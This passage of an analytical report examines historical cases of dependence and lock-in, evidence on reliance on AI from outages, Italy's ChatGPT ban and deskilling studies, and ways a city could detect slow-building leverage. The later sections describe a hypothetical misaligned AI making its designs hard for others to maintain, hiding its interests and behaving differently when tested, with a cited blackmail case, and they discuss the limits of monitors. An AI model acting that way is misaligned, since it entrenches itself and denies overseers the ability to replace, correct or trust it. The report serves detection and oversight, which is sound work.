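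Pesticide manufacturers profited from the extra spraying, but no single manufacturer had much leverage over the valley, because several companies sold similar products and resistance made each product less valuable. Some modern farms are in a more difficult position. Monsanto sold crops that could survive its weedkiller Roundup, and after weeds became resistant to Roundup, it sold crops that could also survive a second weedkiller. Monsanto probably would have preferred Roundup to keep working, but it was well placed to sell the next solution, and farmers who wanted its seeds had to accept its terms.

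### Keyboards and software

The QWERTY keyboard layout dates from the 1870s, when it probably helped to stop the metal arms of typewriters from jamming, and it was the standard by the mid-1890s. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David argued that we have been stuck with it for reasons unrelated to its quality. Typists learned QWERTY because most offices had it, offices bought it because most typists knew it, and nobody wanted to waste the training.

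The economist Brian Arthur showed in 1989 how a market could get locked in to one product even if every buyer made a sensible choice. Suppose half of all buyers prefer product A by 10 points and the other half prefer product B by the same amount. Each existing user adds 0.1 points to a product's value, perhaps because there are more people to exchange files with. If A gets more than 100 users ahead, those extra users add more than 10 points to its value, and even people who like B better will buy A. Buyers arrive in random order, so one product will eventually get that far ahead, but nobody can predict which. If A wins but B would have improved faster with use, the market may have settled on the worse product for good.

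David's main evidence that QWERTY is worse was a US Navy experiment with a rival layout that August Dvorak had patented in 1936. Typists supposedly became so much faster on it that the gain paid for their retraining within ten days of full-time work. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), finding that the experiment was badly designed and that Dvorak had probably helped run it. In a more careful government study in 1956, ten typists switching to Dvorak's layout needed almost a month of training at four hours a day to regain their old speed. When they and a group of QWERTY typists then received further training, the QWERTY group improved more.

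Liebowitz and Margolis also argued more generally that when a lock-in costs users a great deal, anyone who can help them escape has an opportunity to profit. If an employer could have recovered the cost of retraining typists in ten days, some employer would have done it and made money. I think their argument about keyboards was the more convincing one.

 Their reply works less well for products that people have to share, because nobody can profit from leaving alone.

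QWERTY may be an example of lock-in that gives nobody bargaining power, because nobody owns the layout and can raise its price. Software usually has an owner who can. In 2023 the chipmaker Broadcom bought VMware, whose software lets one computer do the work of many, and moved customers from permanent licences to subscriptions. The telephone company AT&T sued in 2024, saying Broadcom had proposed to increase its annual bill by 1,050%. They settled that November without publishing the terms. Liebowitz and Margolis would point out that software leaders do lose their position, as WordPerfect did to Microsoft Word in the early 1990s. But a large company may need several years to switch, and the owner can charge it a great deal in the meantime.

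### The six cases compared

| Case | Intended? | Time to build | What the stronger side got | Ways out | Cost of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary alliances | Yes, by the 1790s | Decades | Payments, then land | War | Often the whole state |
| German trade | Partly | A few years, on older ties | Food, raw materials, some influence | British and French buyers | Loss of the main market |
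| Russian gas | Partly | Decades | Profits, some concessions | LNG, lower demand | Very high prices, a mild recession in Germany |
| Rare earths | Partly | About two decades | Little that lasted after 2010, a better trade deal in 2025 | New mines and refineries | Years of public support |
| Pesticides in Cañete | No | About seven years | More sales | Natural predators | Low |
| QWERTY | No | About two decades | Nothing | The Dvorak layout | About a month of retraining |

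Whether a dependence was created deliberately is a poor predictor of how hard it is to escape. Farmers in Cañete became dependent by accident and escaped quite easily. AT&T's dependence on VMware also began with ordinary purchases, long before Broadcom owned VMware, but it was difficult to leave. Whether people have an alternative matters more. The Company's clients had lost their alternatives, while European gas buyers could turn to Norway and the United States.

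### Whether using leverage drives customers away

Liu and Yang find that governments import less from a partner when relations sour, which suggests that a supplier who uses its leverage will lose some of it. Japan's response in 2010, Europe's in 2022 and the Pentagon's replacement of Claude all fit this well. But Europe kept buying Russian gas after the cuts of 2006, 2009 and 2014. Those cuts were short, and once the gas was flowing again, the cheapest choice for any one company was to keep buying it.

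So customers seem to leave a supplier only if the shock is large enough and they have an alternative. Even then, they may stop diversifying too early. Investors let Molycorp fail when rare earth prices fell, and Europe replaced much of its Russian gas with gas from one other country. A government that wants to reduce a supplier's leverage has to keep paying for an alternative even in years when it looks like a waste of money.

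A supplier may do better by never making an open demand if its customers are likely to stay. Suppose they do it favours worth 5 a year because they don't want to lose its services. An open demand would bring in 40 at once, but the customers would then leave. If the supplier values each year's favours at 95% of the previous year's, favours that continue forever are worth 5 / (1 − 0.95) = 100, so it should not make the demand. If there is also a 20% chance each year that the customers will leave anyway, the favours are worth only 5 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.8), or about 21, and it should make the demand now.

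This suggests that a supplier that sees its customers building an alternative may use its leverage before the alternative is ready, because it has less to lose. Customers who plan to leave are therefore safer if they build up stocks and a temporary replacement before announcing their departure.

The historical evidence on quiet leverage is mixed. The East India Company gained more from decades of routine payments than China did from its quotas, but the Company also had an army. Germany rarely threatened openly to stop trading with its neighbours, and it is hard to show that they gave it much in return. China's current approach lies between silence and a full cut-off. Everyone has seen what its controls can do, but American factories can still get their magnets. This approach has worked for about a year, which is too short to call it a success.

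### How far the cases apply to AI

These cases are famous because they mattered, so they are a poor guide to how often dependence turns into leverage. Norway now provides about 30% of the EU's gas imports, and few people outside the industry think about it. Most dependence is probably this uneventful. But historians may also miss some cases of leverage, because a supplier whose customers are afraid to annoy it can get what it wants for years without a crisis. To find out how common leverage is, researchers would need to start from a list of dependent relationships and follow all of them.

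The suppliers in these cases also had visible interests. When Russia cut off gas in 2022, European governments disagreed about what to do, but they knew Russia had interests of its own. A misaligned AI might be able to conceal its interests. The pesticide case may be a better guide, because the growers had no enemy to suspect and learned of the problem only when their yields fell. But they could count the insects and compare harvests. Similar checks would be harder for a city whose AI also wrote the reports.

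American companies helped Europe because they wanted to sell it gas, and Lynas helped Japan because it wanted to sell it rare earths. AI companies have the same motive to help a rival's customers today, but this competition would help a city much less if the rival AIs were not really independent of one another.

The Company's directors recalled Wellesley in 1805, largely because his wars were so expensive, but the alliances continued for decades after his death because treaties, archives and a chain of officials kept the policy going. A misaligned AI with a hidden plan could not use such open means to pass it from one model to the next.

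AI could be easier to replace than a pipeline or a refinery, since a company can copy software in minutes. Germany needed about ten months after Russia's invasion of Ukraine to open its first LNG terminal, and that was unusually quick. But German engineers could design the terminal without Gazprom's help. A city that had laid off its own engineers might have to rely on an AI to plan how to replace the one it uses.

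## How hard it would be to stop using AI today

Most people who use AI at work have already had to do without it for an hour or two, because the services often fail. Researchers can learn a lot from these outages, because the most direct way to measure dependence on AI is to see what happens without it.

How hard it would be to stop using AI depends on who loses access and what they lose access to. A person may find it hard to work or cope without AI. An organisation may rely on a single supplier because its software and records work only with that company's models. An organisation or a whole economy may also rely on AI in general, because its work would not get done without it. Having a second supplier helps only with reliance on a single supplier. It would not restore a programmer's lost skill, or help if a government shut down every advanced model at once.

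### When AI services go down

Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, counted disruptions lasting between an hour and a day in AI services for software developers. From January 2025 to October 2026, Anthropic had 303 disruptions, totalling 838 hours, and OpenAI had 175, totalling 887 hours. Each company's services were therefore disrupted about 5% of the time, though a disruption does not always stop everyone from working. If the two companies' disruptions were unrelated, both would have one at the same time only about 0.3% of the time, or roughly one day a year.

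That is a good argument for having a second supplier, but both suppliers could fail at once, because two AI companies may well rent computers from the same cloud provider. AI companies rarely explain their failures, but when they have, they have blamed a cloud provider or similar outside service 27% of the time.

Wu also studied how outages affected people who write programs that trade automatically on Ethereum, a public blockchain that records the release of each program and every trade it makes. The table shows how many accounts released a new program around an eight-hour disruption at Anthropic or OpenAI, compared with the usual number.

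| | Accounts releasing a program | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the disruption | 67% of usual | 49–92% |
| One day later | 82% | 57–117% |
| Two days later | 66% | 51–86% |
| Three days later | 123% | 90–169% |

Over the four days, releases were about 15% below normal, so the rebound on the last day made up for only about a quarter of the earlier shortfall. These estimates are rough, and the rebound could be due to chance.

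During outages, programs that were already running made 99% of their normal number of arbitrage trades, which profit from price differences between exchanges. These programs have to act within milliseconds and a large AI model takes several seconds to answer, so they don't use one. Forced sales of borrowers' collateral fell sharply during outages, but Wu could not establish why.

An AI outage would affect our city much more if the AI ran the power grid than if it had only built the grid's control software. Losing an AI that adjusted the grid every few seconds could cause a blackout, while losing one that had only written the software would delay the next upgrade.

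The blockchain does not record which traders use AI, or which of them switch to another company's model when theirs fails. The fall of a third is therefore an average that includes traders who never used AI and those who quickly found a substitute. Traders who relied on AI and could not switch may have lost much more. Among the accounts Wu followed most closely, the number releasing programs of any kind more than tripled between early 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, which fits the idea that AI has made programs easier to write. Some of the newcomers may never have been able to write such programs themselves, so they could not go back to working without AI.

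*Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) examined eight major ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023. Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market* reports that trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6% below average during those outages. This shows that investors were using ChatGPT, but not that they lost money without it, since many could have traded later. Cheng told Lee that big financial institutions use several AI tools, so the fear that one outage could shut down the market is "unwarranted because competing tools are available". He also warned that rival models can all lead people to the same mistake, which a second supplier would not prevent.

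### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. OpenAI cut off users in Italy and restored their access four weeks later. Because the ban was sudden and applied to one country, researchers could compare Italians with people elsewhere who still had ChatGPT.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 people in Italy, France and Portugal who used GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They measured output over 16 weeks by counting new projects, changes to code and proposed changes. During Italy's ban on ChatGPT, Italian output fell by 6.4% relative to the other two countries, then returned to normal after the ban ended. That average includes programmers who had never tried ChatGPT. If a quarter of the Italian programmers had been using it, their output would have fallen by about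 26%.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), another study of the same ban, found almost the opposite for beginners. It compared the first four working days of the ban with the same days of the previous week. Experienced programmers produced about as much as usual overall, although they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers produced more and better work. They were about 10% more likely to be active on GitHub in the first two working days, and the effect then shrank. Kreitmeir and Raschky think ChatGPT may have been slowing beginners down, because its code was often wrong and they had trouble spotting the errors.

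Bonabi and colleagues, by contrast, found that beginners' output suffered most from the ban. The findings may differ partly because Bonabi and colleagues observed all four weeks, and a programmer can finish something this week without ChatGPT but still start fewer projects next week. The results also seem to depend on what researchers count. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), an earlier version of Kreitmeir and Raschky's paper, reported that software releases dropped for two working days and then quickly recovered.

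Financial analysts seem to have had more trouble. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025) found that, during the ban, Italian analysts issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies, and that forecasts became less accurate. The effect was stronger among analysts who appeared to have used AI in their earlier reports.

The ban removed only ChatGPT, so programmers in Italy could still use Claude, Google's Bard and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology. They could also reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location, and Kreitmeir and Raschky found tentative signs that many did. Bonabi and colleagues tested for such workarounds and concluded that they made little difference to their results. Even so, ChatGPT was only four months old when the ban began, so Italian programmers still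 had nearly all their earlier skills and habits. The ban is therefore a poor guide to what programmers would lose today, when many of them have relied on AI for years.

### Skills that people lose or never learn

The best-known evidence that experienced people can lose a skill by using AI comes from doctors. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined four Polish centres that introduced an AI to point out possible growths during colonoscopies. The doctors used it for some patients but not others. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it.

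One explanation is that the doctors had got used to relying on the AI to point out growths. But the study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never received the AI. The patients were different in the two periods, and the doctors were much busier in the second, when the study counted 1,382 examinations with and without AI. Tired or hurried doctors might find fewer growths for reasons unrelated to AI. Even with the AI switched on, the detection rate was 25.3%, lower than before the doctors had it, which suggests something else had changed as well. A hospital planning to stop using the AI would most want to know whether its doctors' detection rate would recover after a few months without it, and the study did not test this.

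A person who relies on AI can also fail to learn a skill in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised trial at Anthropic in which 52 mostly junior engineers who knew the Python language learned to use Trio, a set of programming tools that was new to all of them. Some had an AI assistant and the others coded by hand. The AI group finished the coding about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be chance. According to Anthropic, the AI group then averaged 50% on a quiz, compared with 67% for the other group.

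The gap was widest on debugging questions. This is worrying because an engineer who took over the city's relay software from an AI would spend much of her time finding faults in code she did not write.

The engineers' scores seemed to depend on how they used the AI. InfoQ (2026) reports that those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write their code scored below 40%. However, the engineers chose how to use it, so the ones who delegated may have been less able or less interested to begin with. The trial also covered only one short exercise, so it is weak evidence of effects over a career.

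Other experiments support the same conclusion. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. Those who had asked for help did worse in the last round, and people asked more often when help was cheaper. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, describes a trial with about a thousand high-school students. Those with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam without the tutor.

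The review also includes a clear success, a trial with 968 people in which participants practised responding with empathy while an AI judged their attempts and gave advice. They improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures, which is a very large effect. These participants did the task themselves, whereas an engineer who has an AI write her code may do hardly any of the coding.

Research that Wu cites on customer-support workers is also more encouraging. Their AI suggested replies while they chatted with customers. When it broke down, workers who had used it for about three months still handled chats faster than they had before they got it, while those who had used it for only a month did not. The workers who had followed its suggestions most closely kept the largest gains. A worker who reads and sends a good reply can remember it for next time. Outages were rare and may have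 happened on unusual days, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

Italy's ChatGPT ban also offers the hopeful side some support, though it is open to doubt. Bonabi and colleagues found that Italians took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages while ChatGPT was unavailable, but the statistical evidence was weak. They also treat taking up a language as acquiring a skill, which Shen and Tamkin's trial gives a reason to question. Engineers in that trial completed their tasks with an unfamiliar tool but often could not explain how it worked.

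Yao (2026) points out in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that two people can produce the same work with AI when only one of them has learned anything. An employer may not notice the difference until the AI is gone. Yao followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025, linking their online practice, where nobody enforced a ban on AI, to supervised, in-person contests that prohibit it. The results fit the idea that such contests admit people who use AI to support their practice and exclude those who use it instead of practising. If our city judged its engineers only by the work they did with AI, it could overestimate how well they would run the grid without it.

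### Reliance in ordinary conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that chatbots were weakening people's control over their own lives. They had AI models rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about the world are false, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions go against their values.

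Researchers can rarely tell from a conversation what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, they rated a conversation as severe if the chatbot confirmed a user's delusion, or if the user handed over many decisions in different parts of life. They also rated reliance, which they did not count as disempowerment in itself. They rated it as moderate if the user had difficulty functioning without the AI, and severe if the user could not function without it.

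| | Severe | Moderate or severe |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 0.076% | about 0.5% |
| Value judgments left to the AI | 0.01–0.08% | about 0.5% |
| Personal decisions or actions left to the AI | 0.01–0.08% | about 0.9% |
| Reliance on the AI | above 0.01% | about 0.3% |

The right-hand column is approximate. It divides the number of conversations that Sharma and colleagues analysed for each pattern by 1.5 million.

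In the worst cases of reliance, people asked the chatbot whether to shower or eat first and worried about reaching their message limit. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the user had no other working source of support. These users have little to fall back on, so an outage could hurt them much more than it would hurt a programmer who is behind on a project.

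Actual harm was harder to find. About 0.048% of conversations contained signs that the user had adopted a false belief and acted on it, and 0.018% contained signs that the user had acted against their own values, such as by sending a message the AI had drafted and then regretting it. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may not go back and tell it.

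The problem seems to have grown. Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users rated thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, especially from about June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. They could not tell why. New models may have behaved differently, people may have become more willing to discuss their troubles, or different people may have been leaving ratings. Users also rated these conversations more favorably than average, so training a chatbot on such ratings could make the problem worse.

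The study was also limited to one company's chatbot, and it treated each conversation separately, so it could not follow a person from week to week. The AI's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, so the two could still have disagreed often about whether a case was "mild" or "moderate".

The study is also weak evidence about institutions. Sharma and colleagues removed purely technical conversations early on, and they do not treat losing a skill as disempowering unless people need it to understand the world or act on their values. For example, they do not consider sailors disempowered because GPS has left them unable to navigate by the stars. If a city engineer asked Claude to rewrite the relay settings, they would probably not have counted the conversation as disempowering, even if nobody at the city could have done the job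 without Claude. Software development made up about 40% of conversations and had one of the lowest rates of potential disempowerment, but it may be where organisations are becoming most dependent.

### Plans for a sudden shutdown

In 2026, American politicians began proposing laws that could make AI systems unavailable with little warning. The AI Kill Switch Act, which members of both parties backed in July, would make developers slow down, suspend or shut off systems that risk causing catastrophic damage. A Republican congressman introduced an AI Emergency Button Act in September. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, argues that such a shutdown could disrupt work around the world and that organisations must plan for it.

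There is much less evidence about how many organisations have such a plan, use several suppliers or keep a working fallback. Cheng's remark that big financial institutions use several tools is informed, but it isn't survey evidence. The American health department searched late for the places where it relied on Claude, which suggests that even large organisations can be badly prepared.

An organisation that wants to be able to replace its AI model needs more than a contract with a second supplier. The second model needs access to the same records and has to work with the organisation's other software, and staff have to know how to use it. The Pentagon took more than six months to replace Claude, even though it had several willing suppliers.

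A fallback that works for one customer may also fail when everyone needs it at once. Suppose three AI companies serve 40%, 35% and 25% of the market, and each has enough spare computers to take on a fifth more work. If the largest shut down, the other two could take on only 12 of its 40 percentage points. The rest of its customers would have no AI, even if they all had contracts with a rival. Companies already seem to run short of spare capacity. In Wu's data, too much demand caused 19% of the disruptions that companies explained.

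The difficulty also depends on how many models are shut down. If a regulator found a dangerous fault in one model, customers could switch to another. But if the fault affected every advanced model, they would have to use older AI, ordinary software or people instead. An organisation that had prepared only for losing its supplier would be unprepared for this, because its plan would rely on another advanced model.

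### The exit cost at each level

Most individuals could probably stop using AI without much difficulty. The main effects would be slower work and some relearning. But a small minority seems to rely on it very heavily, and so many people use AI that even a small minority is a lot of people. If people have 100 million conversations a day with a chatbot, as Sharma and colleagues suppose in one of their estimates, and 0.3% of those conversations involve someone who has trouble functioning without it, that is about 300,000 conversations a day. The number of people would be smaller, because some would have several of those conversations. The difficulty of relearning is especially uncertain, because the studies of lost skill measured how far people had fallen behind and not how long they took to catch up.

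An organisation that leaves one AI supplier seems to face anything from a few days' delay to more than six months' work. The upper estimate is based only on the Pentagon, and a small city whose supplier cut it off overnight could have a much harder time.

Nobody has measured how much people would lose by giving up AI altogether. In the studies of outages and of Italy's ban, rival products generally remained available and most people could expect their usual one back soon. Neither would be true if all AI were shut down, so the losses could be far greater than a 6% fall in output or a third fewer new programs. But people who knew that AI was not coming back would have a reason to relearn old skills and reorganise their work, as European companies did when they lost Russian gas. The studies cannot show how quickly that would happen, because the longest interruption they cover lasted four weeks,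 in the spring of 2023.

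## How a slow build-up of leverage could be detected

A city could measure its dependence on AI repeatedly over the years to see whether its supplier was gaining leverage. To find out whether anyone intended this, the city would need separate evidence about what the supplier chose when the supplier had more than one good option.

### Five things a city could measure

| Measure | How the city could take it | How it can mislead |
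|---|---|---|
| Time to replace | Move one district to a rival's AI and count the weeks until it works as well | Moving one district is easier than moving ten |
| Loss during a planned shutdown | Turn the AI off for a set period and add up the cost of outages and extra staff | A short shutdown misses problems that build up slowly |
| Share of repairs others can make | Give a random sample of faults to outside engineers before calling the supplier | There may be only a few faults a year |
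| Independent suppliers | Count the suppliers that could do the job, treating any that share a model or cloud provider as one | Suppliers may share parts that nobody knows about |
| Staff able to work unaided | Test staff without AI and compare the number who pass with the number a shift needs | People practise for the test |

Small changes in these measures can add up to a large one. Suppose replacing the AI would take 26 weeks and each week without it would cost the city $1.5 million, for a total of $39 million. If both figures grow by 10% a year, the total reaches about $101 million after five years, although neither figure has doubled.

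Counting trained staff can reveal a growing dependence earlier than a shutdown test can. If running the grid by hand takes twelve people and the city starts with twenty, it can lose one a year for eight years and still pass every shutdown test before failing in the ninth year.

The city also needs to know how much the supplier depends on it. Mohseni recommends monitoring how far AI systems still rely on people for labour, chips and power. The city could do a simple version of this by estimating what the supplier would lose if the contract ended.

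A single score combining all this would depend heavily on how the parts were weighted. Sienicki and Sienicki face this problem when they define a gap between what AI can do and what people can control. They admit that neither side of the gap has an agreed measure, so subtracting one from the other means little unless the definitions are fixed and comparable. They also point out that the gap can grow and still be safe, or hold steady at a level that may have been unsafe from the start. A city therefore needs to set a minimum as well as track the trend. It could decide, for example, that it must always be able to restore power to its hospitals within four hours without the AI.

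### Why comparing each year with the last fails

Suppose the city's fallback gets 3% worse every year, and the city's estimates of it are typically off by 5% of the starting value. The difference between two estimates is then typically off by about 7% (5% × √2), because both contain errors. Statisticians often take a change seriously only if it is at least twice its typical error, so one year's fall of 3% would be far below the threshold of about 14%.

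| Year | True fallback (start = 100) | Fall since last year ÷ typical error | Fall since the start ÷ typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 91.3 | 0.40 | 1.24 |
| 5 | 85.9 | 0.38 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 73.7 | 0.32 | 3.71 |

A council that compares each year with the one before has about a 6% chance of an alarm in the first year, compared with 2% if nothing had changed. That chance doesn't rise in later years, and by the end of ten years the council has lost 26% of its fallback. A council that compares every year with the same starting point has an even chance of an alarm by year five.

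In the earlier bargaining example, the city ended up worse off than before AI once its fallback dropped below 60. A fallback that starts at 80 and loses 3% a year drops below 60 in the tenth year, so an alarm in year five would leave about five years to train new engineers or bring in a rival.

The first measurement needs extra care because every later one is compared with it. If the city takes four independent measurements in the first year and averages them, the alarm should come about a year sooner. The city could also fit a trend line to all the results instead of comparing only the first and last. After ten years, the line's slope would be 5.5 times its typical error, while the difference between the first and last results would be only 3.7 times its typical error. If the city waits until year five to take its first measurement, it will treat a fallback that has already lost 14% as normal.

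There will also be false alarms. Checking five measures every year for ten years gives 50 comparisons, and about one of them should set off an alarm by chance even if nothing has changed. An alarm is therefore a reason to measure again before cancelling a contract.

The 3% and 5% figures are invented. A city with much better measurements could rely on yearly comparisons, but one whose measurements were off by 20% might notice no change in ten years with either method. The errors also have to be random. If a consultant overestimates the crew's ability by the same amount every year, the trend will be right but the level will be wrong, so the city may think it is above its minimum when it isn't.

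### A suspicious pattern of repairs

A careful saboteur would keep failure rates normal, so the obvious check of comparing those rates could miss the sabotage. Suppose the grid has 800 similar components, half built by the AI and half by other suppliers. Over several years, 24 of the AI's components and 20 of the others fail, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Now suppose the city also records who managed to repair each one.

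| | Failures | Only the original supplier could repair | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built by the AI | 24 | 18 | 75% |
| Built by others | 20 | 4 | 20% |

Chance alone would produce a gap of 55 percentage points between the two groups less than once in a thousand tries. The original supplier had to repair 22 of the 44 failures, or half. If half were the true rate for both groups, the gap between them would typically be about 15 points (the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 × (1/24 + 1/20) is 0.151). The actual gap is about 3.6 times as large, a ratio statisticians call z.

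So the repair pattern looks suspicious even though the failure rate doesn't. But most cities would never see the pattern, because maintenance records tend to cover what broke and what it cost, and a city that always calls the original supplier never learns whether anyone else could have done the work. To find out, it would have to let outsiders attempt each repair with the same documents and deadline as the supplier.

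A small city might also have too few failures for the test to be useful. With a quarter as many failures in the same proportions, z would be only 1.8, which is too weak to act on. Cities that used the same supplier could solve this by pooling their repair records.

### Whether honest complexity explains it

The pattern shows that the AI's components are harder for outsiders to repair, but this could be harmless, because the city may have given the AI its hardest jobs. To check, the city could ask an engineer to sort the jobs into simple and complex ones. The table shows two possible results, both consistent with the totals above. Each entry is the number of failures that only the original supplier could repair.

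| | Simple jobs | Complex jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Others' components | 0 of 15 | 4 of 5 |
| AI's components, if complexity explains the pattern | 0 of 4 | 18 of 20 |
| AI's components, if it does not | 13 of 18 | 5 of 6 |

In the middle row, outsiders can repair all the simple components the AI built and struggle with complex ones no matter who built them. They fail on more of the AI's components only because it had more complex jobs. In the bottom row, outsiders fail on 13 of the 18 simple components the AI built and on none of the simple ones from other suppliers, a gap that the difficulty of the jobs can't explain.

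The engineer has to grade the job the component was supposed to do, not the finished design. An AI can give a simple job a complicated design, and grading the design would hide what the city is looking for. She should also grade without knowing who built the component or whether anyone could repair it, because a component that three engineers have just failed to repair is bound to look complex.

Even the result in the bottom row could be unintentional, because training may have rewarded the AI for compact or unusually efficient designs, which happen to be hard to follow. The city could ask the AI to redo some of the jobs so that an outside engineer could maintain the result. If the new designs cost more or worked less well, the AI had a practical reason for the old ones. If they were just as good, the complexity of the old ones would be much harder to justify, although the AI might only have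 been careless.

An experiment could test intention more directly by checking whether the AI makes the same choices when a competitor would get the later work. Suppose the city gives the AI 80 similar jobs. For half of them, chosen at random, the city tells the AI that it will do all future maintenance, and for the rest, that another company will. The city then gives every design to outside engineers. If they can't maintain 24 of the 40 designs in the first half but only 12 of the 40 in the second, the difference has a z-score of 2.7. Because the jobs were alike, this would be good evidence that the AI's choices depended on who would do the maintenance.

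Finding no difference between the two halves would be much less informative, because an AI that built obscure components out of habit would do so in both, and so would one that recognised the experiment. The second possibility is realistic, since Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive far less often when it stated that it was being tested. The experiment also involves telling the AI something false about half the jobs unless the city really does give that maintenance to another company, which it probably should.

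The city could also check whether breakdowns become more common shortly before contract renewals, or when the council starts talking to a rival, since the timing of genuine faults should not depend on either. It should have somebody else make the repairs at unpredictable times too, since Siemens found Tinley's code only because he was away when the spreadsheets broke.

### Looking inside the model

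Inspecting the AI would be a simpler way to find out why it chose a design. Current models often write out their reasoning before they act, and developers use other AI systems to check that reasoning for trouble. The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell what an AI is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from evidence such as its actions and outputs.

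AI systems seem to be getting harder to monitor. In May 2026, AISI mapped how three kinds of oversight could weaken: auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes this work, which drew on 25 expert interviews. Since then, AISI has tracked the properties that affect oversight in its tests of new models. On 2 December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI's accompanying statement, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), adds that developers still can't guarantee that their systems will behave as intended, which makes oversight more important.

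Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, shares this concern. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) explains that models now do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. The team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of how a model works, but now prioritizes research that could help with safety within about 18 months, including monitors that examine a model's internal activity directly. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made by December 2025.

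If one of these monitors showed that the AI had considered a well-documented repair and rejected it because another company could have maintained it, the council would know that the AI was deliberately making itself harder to replace. But finding nothing would not clear the AI. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment but warns that "failure to do so tells us little".

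Engineered dependence is also hard to detect. A monitor usually has to judge whether an action is wrong when the AI takes it, such as deleting a file without permission. A relay setting that stops the outages is what the city asked for, so a monitor reading the AI's actions would have no reason to object to it. The monitor would need instructions to flag any case where the AI passed over an equally good design that others could maintain, and it would still have to know which other designs were possible.

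So for now, the city can't rely on inspection to establish intent. It would do better to decide in advance how much repair work it will let any supplier do exclusively, whatever the reason.

### Rules borrowed from finance and cloud computing

Financial regulators already worry about banks that can't leave a technology supplier. The most detailed rules are in the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. DORA requires each firm to keep a register of its technology contracts. Before signing a contract for an important function, the firm must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the firm already relies too much on that supplier or on companies closely connected to it.

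Firms also need an exit plan for each important service. They must identify alternatives, test the plan "sufficiently" and be able to leave without disrupting their business or harming customers. The contract must require the supplier to keep providing the service during a transition period, and it must give the firm the right to inspect and audit the supplier. A transition period can remove much of a customer's dependence, as it did for our city when a rival was available.

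DORA also gives the EU's financial supervisors direct oversight of critical suppliers. They published the first list of these suppliers in November 2025, after using firms' registers to judge how much damage a failure would cause and how easily firms could switch (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). The list has 19 suppliers (Sikder, *EU Regulators Advance Third-Party ICT Oversight Under DORA and Reiterate Crypto Warnings*, 2026), including the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft (National Technology News, *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*). None of the 19 mainly develops AI models, though the big cloud companies sell access to such models. Supervision began in 2026 with about 30 supervisors, and firms remain responsible for their own dependencies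 (PayTechLaw, *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*).

DORA comes closest to measuring time to replace, but it leaves open how realistic a test has to be. A bank might meet the requirement just by discussing its plan around a table. Each bank also tests its plan alone, so the tests wouldn't reveal whether a hundred banks had all named the same alternative supplier. Supervisors could find that in the registers, but they couldn't find a pattern of exclusive repairs there, because the registers list contracts and not who fixed what. DORA's best-known tests check for ways to break into a firm's systems. EUR-Lex's *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector* says firms must run these tests at least every three years, but they don't show how a firm would manage if a supplier left.

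Britain's rules for critical third parties, in force since January 2025, put more of the work on the supplier. The Treasury can designate a company whose failure would threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. That company then has to map the resources behind its important services, test every year whether it could keep them running through severe disruption, and prepare for a service to end. By January 2026 the Treasury had not designated any companies, and the House of Commons Treasury Committee was urging it to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026.

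These tests are useful for showing whether the supplier can survive a crisis, but they don't show whether its customers could survive without it. A supplier that almost never fails will do very well in the tests, but its customers will have had the least practice at managing alone.

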